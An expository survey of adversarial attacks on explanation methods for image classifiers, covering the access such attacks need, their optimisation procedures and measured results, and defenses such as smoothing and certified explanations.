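# Attacks on model explanations: the access they require and how feasible they are

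## What an attack on an explanation is, and what access means

An explanation of a machine-learning prediction is an output, computed after training, that attributes the prediction to features of the input or to examples in the training data. People want explanations because most modern models are neural networks, which compute their answers from millions of numerical parameters (the weights) without producing a reason that a person could check. For an image, the explanation is usually a map with a relevance score for each pixel, called an explanation map or a saliency map. A doctor whose software labels a tissue image "malignant" can see from the map which region led to the label, and might even use it to choose a biopsy site.

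An attack on an explanation changes that map, often without changing the label. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gave an early demonstration. In one of its examples, a network correctly classified a photograph of a trailer truck. The attack then altered each pixel by at most 8 units (presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255), too little for a viewer to notice. The network still returned "trailer truck", but the relevance moved to a cloud above the truck. Anyone who trusted the second map would conclude that the network had used the cloud to identify the truck.

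Many such attacks now exist. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers, and its main table lists 23 works that manipulate explanations. It is much less clear whether anyone could carry out these attacks against a system in use. Some researchers think no one could, because the attacks need too much access.

### Six ways to compute an explanation

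The simple gradient is the cheapest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$:

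$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

The simple gradient gives a pixel a high score if a small change to it would change the class score a lot. Its weakness is saturation, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the simple gradient gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ produced the whole output.

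Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the score for $x$ is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

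DeepLIFT also works from a reference input, $x^0$. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference and pass the differences back through the network in one sweep. For a nonlinear unit, their Rescale rule uses the ratio of finite changes, $\Delta y/\Delta x$, instead of the derivative used in backpropagation. The contributions $C_i$ of the inputs then satisfy $\sum_i C_i = f(x) - f(x^0)$.

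SHAP borrows from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as players who join one at a time, and credit feature $i$ with its average effect on the output over all orders of joining:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $f_x(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice software approximates the sum.

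LIME, an earlier method that Lundberg and Lee restate, switches parts of the input on and off, records what the model returns, and fits a simple model $g$ to those answers:

$$\arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches the real model $f$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to variants close to the original input, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

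Influence functions credit training examples instead of pixels. The formula, which Ghorbani and colleagues take from Koh and Liang, estimates how the loss on a test example $z_t$ would respond if a training example $z_i$ counted for slightly more:

$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $H_\theta$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The output is a list of training images, ranked from most to least important for this prediction.

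These methods can disagree even without an attack. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients credits $x_1$ with everything, while the averaging behind SHAP splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. So a difference between two explanations is evidence of an attack only if the same method, with the same settings, produced both.

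### The attack as an optimisation problem

Ghorbani and colleagues write the problem down as a search for a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$:

$$\arg\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\;\; \mathrm{Prediction}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{Prediction}(x)$$

Here $I$ is the explanation and $D$ measures how far apart two explanations are. The first constraint caps the change to any single pixel at $\epsilon$, so that the picture looks the same, and the second keeps the predicted label. The second constraint is loose, since a network's confidence could drop from 99% to 51% without changing the label. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) therefore also tries to keep the probability of the predicted class from changing.

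The explanation method still works correctly under an attack of this kind. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient it computes at the altered image is accurate, and that the fragility belongs to the network, whose local behaviour differs sharply between two images that look alike. This is little help to a user who wants to know why the network classified an image as a truck, because the two images still get different explanations.

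Attackers may have aims other than changing the map while keeping the label. *SoK*, a 2024 systematization of the field by Noppel and Wressnegger, sorts attackers' aims by what happens to the prediction and the explanation. A prediction-preserving attack keeps the prediction and alters the explanation, as with the truck. An explanation-preserving attack forces a wrong label but leaves the explanation as it would have been, so an analyst who inspects the map finds nothing odd. A dual attack alters both the prediction and the explanation.

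Attacks that change the explanation can be untargeted or targeted. The attacker tries to move the explanation as far as possible from the original in an untargeted attack, and as close as possible to a chosen explanation $r_t$ in a targeted one. Noppel and Wressnegger add a semi-targeted kind, where the target depends on the input, for instance the original map with high and low relevance swapped. For a single image, this is the same as a targeted attack. Papers don't use these terms consistently; the "targeted" truck attack, for example, specified only a region where the relevance should gather, not a complete map.

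Targeted attacks are harder, and some targets are impossible to achieve. For example, integrated gradients cannot return a map of zeros unless the model's output for the input equals its output at the baseline, because the scores must sum to the difference between the two outputs.

### Measures of success

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ most relevant pixels that are still among the top $k$ after the attack. It suits a reader who only looks at the bright spots, but it drops very easily. When Ghorbani and colleagues changed each pixel by plus or minus 8 at random, less than 30% of the 1,000 most relevant pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, though the general shape of the maps stayed much the same. A low overlap therefore means little unless it is compared with the overlap after random noise of the same size.

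Spearman's rank correlation compares how two explanations rank all the pixels. It is 1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. Because every rank counts, the thousands of pixels that nobody would look at can dominate the result.

Squared error, the sum of $(z_i - z'_i)^2$ over all pixels of the two maps $z$ and $z'$, is a natural choice for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants the explanation to be close to a specific map. Defenders can use it too. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a training method that penalises the squared distance between the explanations of neighbouring inputs.

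Pesce and colleagues measure the summed absolute change, $\sum_i |z_i - z'_i|$, divide it by the size of the original explanation and report a percentage. Zero means that the maps are identical, and the figure can exceed 100%. It also depends on scale, so if every score in a map doubled, the change would be 100%, while the top-$k$ overlap and the rank correlation would both show no change. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid this by normalising each map to a fixed total before comparing them.

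One more measure concerns the input. The cap $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel but takes no account of how the changes look together. The Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM) compares two images $x$ and $y$ in local windows, on brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

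Here $\mu$ denotes a mean pixel value, $\sigma^2$ a variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, while $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominators away from zero. Scores range from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1. SSIM only approximates human perception, so a high score does not prove that a person would miss the change.

### What "access" runs together

The "access to the model" that an attack needs can mean what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, or how much work the attack takes. An attack may require a lot of one and almost none of the others.

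Attackers are usually classified by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only what the system returns. That may be a label, probabilities for every class, or those probabilities and an explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger also count the explanation method and its parameters among the things an attacker may know, and rightly, since an attacker could have all of a network's weights without knowing whether its operator uses integrated gradients or LIME. Baniecki and Biecek find that most published attacks assume at least that the model is a neural network. In their table, 14 of the 23 attacks are labeled this way, and the other nine are labeled as working on any type of model.

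Noppel and Wressnegger classify threat models by what the attacker can change. In input manipulation, the attacker changes the input but not the model. This is the most studied kind, and 16 of the 30 works in their table use only this. The attacker may have to keep the change invisible, find one change that works on every input, or confine the change to a small patch of the image.

Model manipulation changes the weights or replaces the model. To be invisible here, the new model has to pass whatever tests its owner runs. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish between a manipulated model whose test accuracy is at most $\epsilon$ below the original's and one that gives a different answer from the original on at most a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. The second condition is much stricter, because two models that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on 20% of them if they never err on the same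 ones. An attacker may also change the weights indirectly by planting doctored examples in the training data.

System manipulation is the strongest power, because the attacker controls the entire pipeline, from input to displayed explanation. The attacker can keep the original model's predictions and generate the explanations from a different model that behaves better. A company that runs its own scoring system already has this control, though an outside hacker seems unlikely to gain it.

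The work an attack takes can be counted in steps and queries. A multi-step attack improves its change over many iterations, each using feedback from the model, while a single-step attack computes its change once. Ghorbani and colleagues ran their attacks on pixel explanations for 300 iterations. Their attack on influence functions takes a single step, but it is still a white-box attack because that step uses the weights and the training images. An attacker with a copy of the weights can run 300 iterations privately, but one without a copy needs at least one query for each round of feedback. A query is an input submitted to somebody else's system, and the operator can log it, charge for it or refuse it.

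The term "black box" can describe either an explanation method or an attacker's access. A black-box explanation method, such as LIME or one version of SHAP, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods, such as simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, need the model's internals. An attacker may have more or less access than the explanation method does. Noppel and Wressnegger list an attack by Tamam and colleagues under white-box explanation methods, while Baniecki and Biecek call it a black-box attack. Both are correct, because the operator computes gradients to draw the explanation map and the attacker sees only the results. Conversely, Baniecki and Biecek place an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP "in a black-box setting", although the attacker supplies the model and can know everything about it.

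Pesce and colleagues write that attacks on explanations have received too little attention because they are impractical, citing the need for access to the model, the ability to modify its weights, and many steps. These are separate requirements of knowledge, power to change things, and work, and a given attack may not have all of them. The truck attack needed the weights and 300 steps, but it changed only a picture. A lender that doctors its own credit model has to change a great deal, but already has all the permissions it needs. Whether the access an attack requires makes it impractical therefore depends on the kind of access and who already has it.

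## Attacks computed from the model's weights

An attacker with a copy of the network can work out which pixels to change, and whether to raise or lower their values, before submitting anything to the real system. Ghorbani and colleagues used this method to move the relevance in an image's explanation from a truck to a cloud.

### Three hundred small steps

The attacker first picks a quantity $D$ that grows as the explanation changes in the desired way, and then repeats a short loop:

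1. Compute the explanation of the current image, and $D$ from the explanation.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If a value is now more than $\epsilon$ away from the original, set it back to that limit.

In symbols, with $x_t$ for the original image and $x^{p}$ for the image after $p$ steps, the move is

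$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x D(x_t, x^{p-1})\bigr)$$

Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$. A pixel that moved the same way every time would reach a limit of 8 after 16 steps, so most of the 300 steps go into correcting earlier moves. The steps can change the label, so at the end the attacker looks through all 300 images and keeps the one with the largest $D$ among those that still get the original label.

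The attack has three versions, which differ in their choice of $D$. Each uses the normalised explanation $I(x)$, whose relevance scores add up to 1, so lowering the scores in one part of the image must raise them in another.

- In the top-$k$ attack, $D = -\sum_{i \in B} I(x)_i$, where $B$ contains the $k$ pixels that were originally the most relevant. The attacker takes relevance away from them and doesn't care where it goes.
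- In the mass-center attack, $D = \|C(x) - C(x_t)\|_2$, where $C$ is the average position of the relevance in the image. The attacker pushes this point as far as possible from where it was.
- In the targeted attack, $D = \sum_{i \in A} I(x)_i$, where $A$ is a region that the attacker has chosen. For the truck, $A$ was the cloud, which a segmentation program had outlined.

### Why the explanation alone is not enough

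Only the second step of the loop, computing the gradient of $D$, requires the weights. The simple gradient is already a derivative of the class score, so the attacker needs a second derivative of the network to calculate how the simple gradient would change if a pixel changed.

If a system returned an explanation map with every prediction, the attacker would see the map for the current image but not how it would change if a pixel changed. In principle, the attacker could find out by changing one value at a time and requesting a new map. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values, so a single step would take about 150,000 queries and 300 steps about 45 million. Some estimation methods need fewer queries, and one published attack uses 50,000. But the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues computes the gradient exactly, which requires the architecture and all the weights.

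Even with the weights, the calculation initially fails for most image classifiers because they use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at $z = 0$, where it doesn't exist. A network built from these units is piecewise linear, so the simple gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundaries. The explanation can therefore change a great deal between two nearby images even though the gradient of $D$ is zero at both, and the attacker can't use that gradient to choose how to change the image.

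The way around this is to rebuild the network with a smooth activation called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

For large $\beta$ this function is almost the same as ReLU, but its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its second derivative at $z = 0$ is $\beta/4$. The attacker copies the network, keeps the weights, replaces the activation in every layer, and computes the altered image on the copy. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the resulting images also work against the original ReLU network. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) describes the swap as a common technique in attacks on ReLU networks. An attacker who can only query a network cannot replace its activations, so this method requires access to the weights.

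### What the attack achieved, and what noise achieves for free

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attack on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, using the pretrained classifier SqueezeNet. They attacked explanations produced by the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The selection at the end of the loop guarantees that the predicted labels stay the same. The network's confidence also changed little, although the attack does not constrain it.

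The random-noise baseline needs no access to the model. It leaves an overlap of under 30% of the top 1,000 pixels, which is low but much more than the 2% or so expected by chance. That chance figure is for two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels drawn from the 50,176 in a 224×224 image. The top-$k$ and mass-center attacks reduced both the overlap and the rank correlation far more than noise did.

The difference between noise and the mass-center attack is clearest in the overall shape of the map. Noise barely changes it, while the attack uses the model's weights to move the relevance to another part of the image. Of the measures that Ghorbani and colleagues tried, the distance moved by the center of relevance agreed best with how different the maps looked. The mass-center attack maximizes this distance, so a high score is expected, but they also judged its maps the most visibly changed.

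Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. In a smaller test on 100 images, the attack also worked on Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes relevance backward through the network by fixed rules and doesn't use the gradient directly. Explanations held up better on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, than on ImageNet. This fits the authors' view that attacks get stronger as the number of pixels grows, but they used a different network for CIFAR-10, so image size may not be the only reason.

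The targeted attack has no average results, because someone has to choose a region for each image. The truck image and a few similar examples show that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

### One step instead of 300

For influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, Ghorbani and colleagues needed no loop. They took a network called Inception v3, kept all its layers fixed except the last, and trained that layer on 1,000 photographs to tell roses from sunflowers. It reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images. The attack then lowers the influence of the three training images that matter most for a given test image:

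$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Bigl(\nabla_{x_t}\sum_{i=1}^{3} I(z_i, z_t)\Bigr)$$

One step is enough if the influence is close to a linear function of the pixels within the small range that the attacker may use. To change a linear function the most, the attacker moves every pixel to its limit in the helpful direction, which the signs of the gradient give. The calculation is manageable because the part of the influence formula that takes the most computation, $H_\theta^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$, doesn't depend on the test image, and because the calculation includes only the weights of the last layer.

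Across 200 test images with a limit of 8, an average of only 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top 5. The influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated, whereas slightly larger random noise only reduced the rank correlation to 0.8. In one example, the network became more confident in its correct classification of a sunflower, but the three training images given as the explanation changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

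This attack takes only one step but requires more knowledge than the attack on maps. Besides the weights and the three training images, the attacker needs the matrix $H_\theta$, which depends on the entire training set, so an outsider may be unable to carry out the attack.

### Why tiny changes add up

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility with the simplest network that has any. It computes the score $S = a(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights, one per input value, and $a$ is a nonlinear activation. The simple gradient is then $a'(w \cdot x)\,w$. For a small change $\delta$, the score that each feature gets in the explanation changes by the fraction

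$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\;a''(w\cdot x)}{a'(w\cdot x)}$$

The attacker controls only $w \cdot \delta$, the shift in the input to the activation. Suppose there are $d$ input values and $w$ has length 1 with all its weights equal, so each weight is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Raising every value by $\epsilon$ produces a shift of $d \times \epsilon/\sqrt{d} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the attacker instead raises or lowers each value by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is only $\epsilon$. For a 224×224 color image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so raising every value has about 388 times the effect of the random changes, even though both change each value by $\epsilon$.

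On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 8 out of 255 is about 0.031. The typical random shift is then 0.031, and the aligned shift is 12.2. Suppose that $a$ is softplus with $\beta = 1$ and that $w \cdot x = 0$, where the slope is 0.5. The random change moves the slope to about 0.508, an increase of 1.6%. The aligned change moves it almost to 1, which doubles the score of every pixel, and the opposite change reduces it to about 0.000005. (The formula above would predict an increase of 610% for the aligned change, because it is only accurate for small shifts.)

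In this network, though, every feature's score changes by the same factor, so the ranking and a normalized map would stay the same. The example therefore explains the size of the effect but not how relevance moves from a truck to a cloud. The aligned change also greatly changes the network's output score, which an attacker who wants to keep the prediction would have to avoid.

With two or more units, relevance can move from one input to another while the score stays the same. For example, a network with two inputs might have the score $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At (0.1, −0.1), the score is 0.1 and the gradient is (1, 0), because only the first unit is active. At (−0.1, 0.1), the score is still 0.1 but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the relevance has moved from the first input to the second. Large networks have many units that a small change can switch on or off. Ghorbani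 and colleagues show algebraically, for a simple two-layer network, that the explanation and the score generally change fastest in different directions. They also measured the angle between these directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the fragility of the explanation and that of the prediction can be orthogonal.

### Copying a chosen map

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) set out to reproduce a complete explanation map of the attacker's choice, a more specific aim than moving relevance into a region. In their opening example, the manipulated explanation map for an ordinary photograph shows the text "this explanation was manipulated".

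Their attacker looks for an altered image $x_{adv}$ that makes the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|I(x_{adv}) - r_t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x_{adv}) - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the explanation and the target map $r_t$. The second is the squared distance between the network's outputs for the altered and the original image, and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. Because $f$ here includes the outputs for all classes, the attacker tries to preserve the full list of probabilities, not just the winning label. Dombrowski and colleagues set no hard limit on the change to each pixel. They only require the result to be a valid image, and they check afterwards how similar it is to the original.

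They too replace ReLU with softplus for the calculation and test the finished image on the original network. In most runs they raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 as the attack ran. A low $\beta$ smooths the kink in ReLU over a wide range, so the attacker gets a useful gradient even far from the kink, while a high $\beta$ brings the softplus network closer to the original. Raising $\beta$ gave slightly better results but wasn't essential.

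The main test used VGG-16, another standard image classifier, and six explanation methods. These included the simple gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction's relevance backward through the layers by fixed rules. For each method, Dombrowski and colleagues made 100 attempts with randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet photographs, altering one photograph so that its explanation matched the other's. In one case, a picture of a dog received the explanation for a picture of a cat. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that using another photograph's explanation as the target ensures that the forged explanation is plausible.

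The classification stayed the same in every case, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. The forged maps were close to their targets, and the altered photographs were close to the originals, as measured by SSIM, correlation and squared error. The pictures were also compared by eye, but not in a test with independent viewers. The attack also worked on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10.

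This attack takes more steps than that of Ghorbani and colleagues. Five of the six explanation methods needed 1,500 iterations on VGG-16, and AlexNet needed 4,000. Integrated gradients, the sixth method, needed 500, but each of its explanations averages gradients at 30 points, which makes about 15,000 gradient calculations per image, not counting the second derivatives. Someone with the weights and a graphics card needs only computing time to do this. The attacker must also know which explanation method the operator uses, because the loss includes the explanation $I$. The attacker has to change only one picture and doesn't need to have the model retrained or fine-tuned.

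### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the attack works. All inputs that the network gives the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any point on the surface is perpendicular to it. An attacker who keeps the score constant moves along this surface, so the explanation can change direction only where the surface bends.

In the network with two inputs, the surface for a score of 0.1 is a line. It runs straight up at $x_1 = 0.1$ until $x_2$ reaches 0, then diagonally to (0, 0.1), and then straight to the left. The gradient turns abruptly at both corners, and at a corner the curvature is infinite. With softplus in place of ReLU the corners become round, and the curvature has a limit. This leads to a bound on how far the explanation can change between two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface, where $I$ is now the gradient scaled to length 1:

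$$\|I(p) - I(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighborhood, and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ along the surface. The proof limits the network's second derivatives by $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the sizes of the weights. Dividing this limit by the smallest gradient norm in the neighborhood gives a limit on the curvature, and integrating the curvature along the path gives the bound.

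Two images can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. In the small network, the straight line between the two points is 0.28 long and the path along the surface is 0.34. The difference can be far greater for a strongly curved surface in 150,528 dimensions, so the bound allows very different explanations for images that look the same. The bound is also proportional to $\beta$. A ReLU network corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, so the bound gives it no protection.

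Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem shows that a smaller $\beta$ lowers the upper bound on how much an explanation can change. They infer that a smaller $\beta$ "provably" makes explanations more robust, but this does not strictly follow, because the actual change may already have been far below the bound. The theorem also covers only the gradient method, though their experiments suggest that something similar holds for LRP. It applies only to the neighborhood of one particular image, and Noppel and Wressnegger note that there may be no single nonzero neighborhood size that works for every image.

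### Smoothing as a defense

The bound suggests an easy defense, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. The operator still predicts with the ReLU network but computes the explanations on a copy that uses softplus with $\beta$ of about 1. In the two-input network, the first input's share of the credit then falls from 52.5% to 47.5% between the two points, instead of from 100% to 0%.

An older method, SmoothGrad, has a similar effect. It makes several noisy copies of the image and averages their explanations. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that β-smoothing gives the same result as SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies. β-smoothing is also faster, because it computes only one explanation, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50.

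Both methods largely recovered the original explanation from images that an attacker had prepared against the unsmoothed method. This is an easy test because the attacker didn't know about the defense. Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed explanations directly. The resulting explanations were considerably further from the target maps, and the changes to the photographs were as visible as before or slightly more visible. But the attacks on β-smoothed explanations were mostly shorter, which could account for some of the apparent robustness. Four of the six ran for 500 iterations and one for 200, whereas five of the six original attacks ran for 1,500. The defense also removes an obstacle for the attacker, because a softplus network has usable second derivatives from the start.

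A more basic objection is that a smoothed explanation describes a different network. At (0.1, −0.1), small changes to the second input have no effect on the output of the two-input ReLU network, yet the β-smoothed map gives that input 47.5% of the credit. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024), stronger smoothing made SmoothGrad maps more stable when the training data varied, but less faithful to the simple gradient.

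Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define the "explanation gap" as the difference between a model and the smooth stand-in that a method actually explains. They estimate it from how much fine-grained detail an explanation map contains. For a small ReLU network, the simple gradient scored 0.390 on their scale and SmoothGrad 0.286, a gap of 0.104. When they trained the network with softplus from the beginning, the simple gradient scored 0.202 and there was no gap, because the network that made the predictions was already smooth. The estimate is rough, since two maps can contain equal amounts of detail in different places. They also measured faithfulness, not resistance to attack, but their result supports smoothing the model rather than only its explanations.

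Other researchers have tried to turn smoothing into a guarantee. An early attempt, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), reports that the guarantees for plain SmoothGrad were too weak, which led to a variant that first simplifies each map. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, simplify further, asking only whether a pixel is among the most relevant K% of the image. They compute the explanation for 100 noisy copies of the image and certify a pixel if the answer is stable enough across them. The result for that pixel then holds, with high confidence, for every change to the image up to a certain total size.

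Anani and colleagues applied this to 12 explanation methods and five ImageNet classifiers. For most gradient-based methods, including the simple gradient and integrated gradients, they could certify close to 0% of the pixels when they explained the input image directly. LRP did much better, as did RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the model's output. These results don't show that LRP would have withstood the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, because the standard guarantee covers only changes with a total length (the square root of the summed squares) of up to 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 12.2, about 120 times as much.

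The remaining option is to train the model differently. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a follow-up from the group that proposed β-smoothing, combines softplus with two changes to training that keep the weights small and directly penalize large second derivatives. Each of the three measures improved robustness against manipulated inputs, and combining them worked best.

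Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also start from curvature. For a one-layer network, they derive a bound much like the earlier one: the change in the explanation is at most the largest second derivative of the activation, times the squared length of the weights, times the size of the change to the input. They then trained networks on images altered to cause wrong labels, a standard defense known as adversarial training, and added a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Adversarial training alone made the explanations more stable to noise in the image but less stable relative to the network's output. An explanation could therefore change while the output hardly did, which is what an attacker on explanations wants. Blurring partly reversed this, but the ordinary network still scored better on that measure on all three datasets.

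The defense lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 66.6% on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Most of that loss came from the adversarial training, not the blurring. Bhusal and colleagues tested stability mainly with random Gaussian noise, which is a much weaker test than an attack by someone who has the weights and can run the 1,500 iterations again on the smoothed network.

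## Attacks prepared on a substitute model or for another explanation method

An attacker who lacks a network's weights can compute the altered image on a different network, called a substitute model, and hope that the image also works on the real one. If the attacker has the weights but doesn't know which explanation method the operator uses, they have to guess the method.

### Forging the label and the map together

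An ordinary adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that the network gives it a wrong label. The explanation map can expose such an attack, because the relevance often ends up in odd places. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, therefore let the attacker choose both the label and the map. Starting from an image $x_0$, the attacker minimizes a joint loss:

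$$\min_{x}\; -\log f_{c}(x) + \lambda\,\|I(x) - r_t\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the wrong label $c$. The first term falls from 4.6 to 0.01 as this probability rises from 1% to 99%. The second term is the squared distance to a target map $r_t$, as in the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, and $\lambda$ balances the two. In the main tests, $r_t$ was the map of the unaltered image, which makes this an explanation-preserving attack.

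Zhang and colleagues attacked four explanation methods, starting with the simple gradient. The second, class activation mapping (CAM), uses the network's last convolutional layer. This layer has many channels, each a coarse grid of activations $a_k[i,j]$ that records where in the image some pattern occurs. CAM adds up the channels, using the weights $w_{k,c}$ that connect them to class $c$:

$$m_c[i,j] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\,a_k[i,j]$$

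MASK searches for a small part of the image that, when replaced with noise, makes the prediction score drop sharply. RTS trains a second network to produce the saliency maps and doesn't use the classifier after training.

The attacker takes up to 1,000 signed gradient steps of the kind used in the truck attack, and uses the first few hundred only to change the label. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, the attack produced the chosen wrong label in 96% to 100% of trials, with an average confidence of at least 98%. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the maps separately, using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels highlighted in both maps divided by the number highlighted in either. The average IoU was above 0.5 for every method, lowest for the simple gradient and above 0.9 for RTS.

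The same test on a competition-winning classifier for skin lesions gave an average IoU above 0.62 for all four methods. In another test, the target map was a random rectangle or circle unrelated to the image. The attack still produced the chosen label in at least 99% of trials. With CAM, the forged map differed from its target by an average of 0.04 per pixel and from the original map by 0.50. The simple gradient was again harder to forge, with a difference of 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the original.

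Integrated gradients places some limit on this independence between label and map, because its scores must sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. If an attacker raises a class probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the scores in that class's map must change by at least 0.8 in total. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind but concede that it may be too loose to stop an attack. Spread over an image's 50,176 pixels, a change of 0.8 averages only 0.000016 per pixel. The bound also compares two maps for the same class, whereas an operator would normally display the map for the predicted label.

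### When the operator uses a different explanation method

Zhang and colleagues also took images prepared for one explanation method and explained them with another. The table gives the average difference per pixel between the maps of the altered and original images, on ResNet-50. The attacker wants this difference to be small. The rows show the method used to produce the map, and the columns show the method for which the attacker prepared the image. The last column shows an ordinary attack, made without regard to the map.

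| Map drawn by | Prepared for simple gradient | Prepared for CAM | Prepared for MASK | Prepared for RTS | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

An attacker who guesses the wrong explanation method loses most of the benefit. In the twelve mismatched pairs, the prepared image did better than the ordinary attack six times, worse five times and equally well once. The 0.74 may be a misprint, since it is so far from the other values. Images prepared for CAM kept some of their advantage, particularly against RTS, where the difference was 0.13 instead of 0.22.

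Zhang and colleagues suggest that each explanation method captures only one aspect of the network's behavior. An attacker can keep the CAM explanation unchanged by preserving the last layer's activations, but the gradients at the pixels may still change, and the simple gradient method would show that change.

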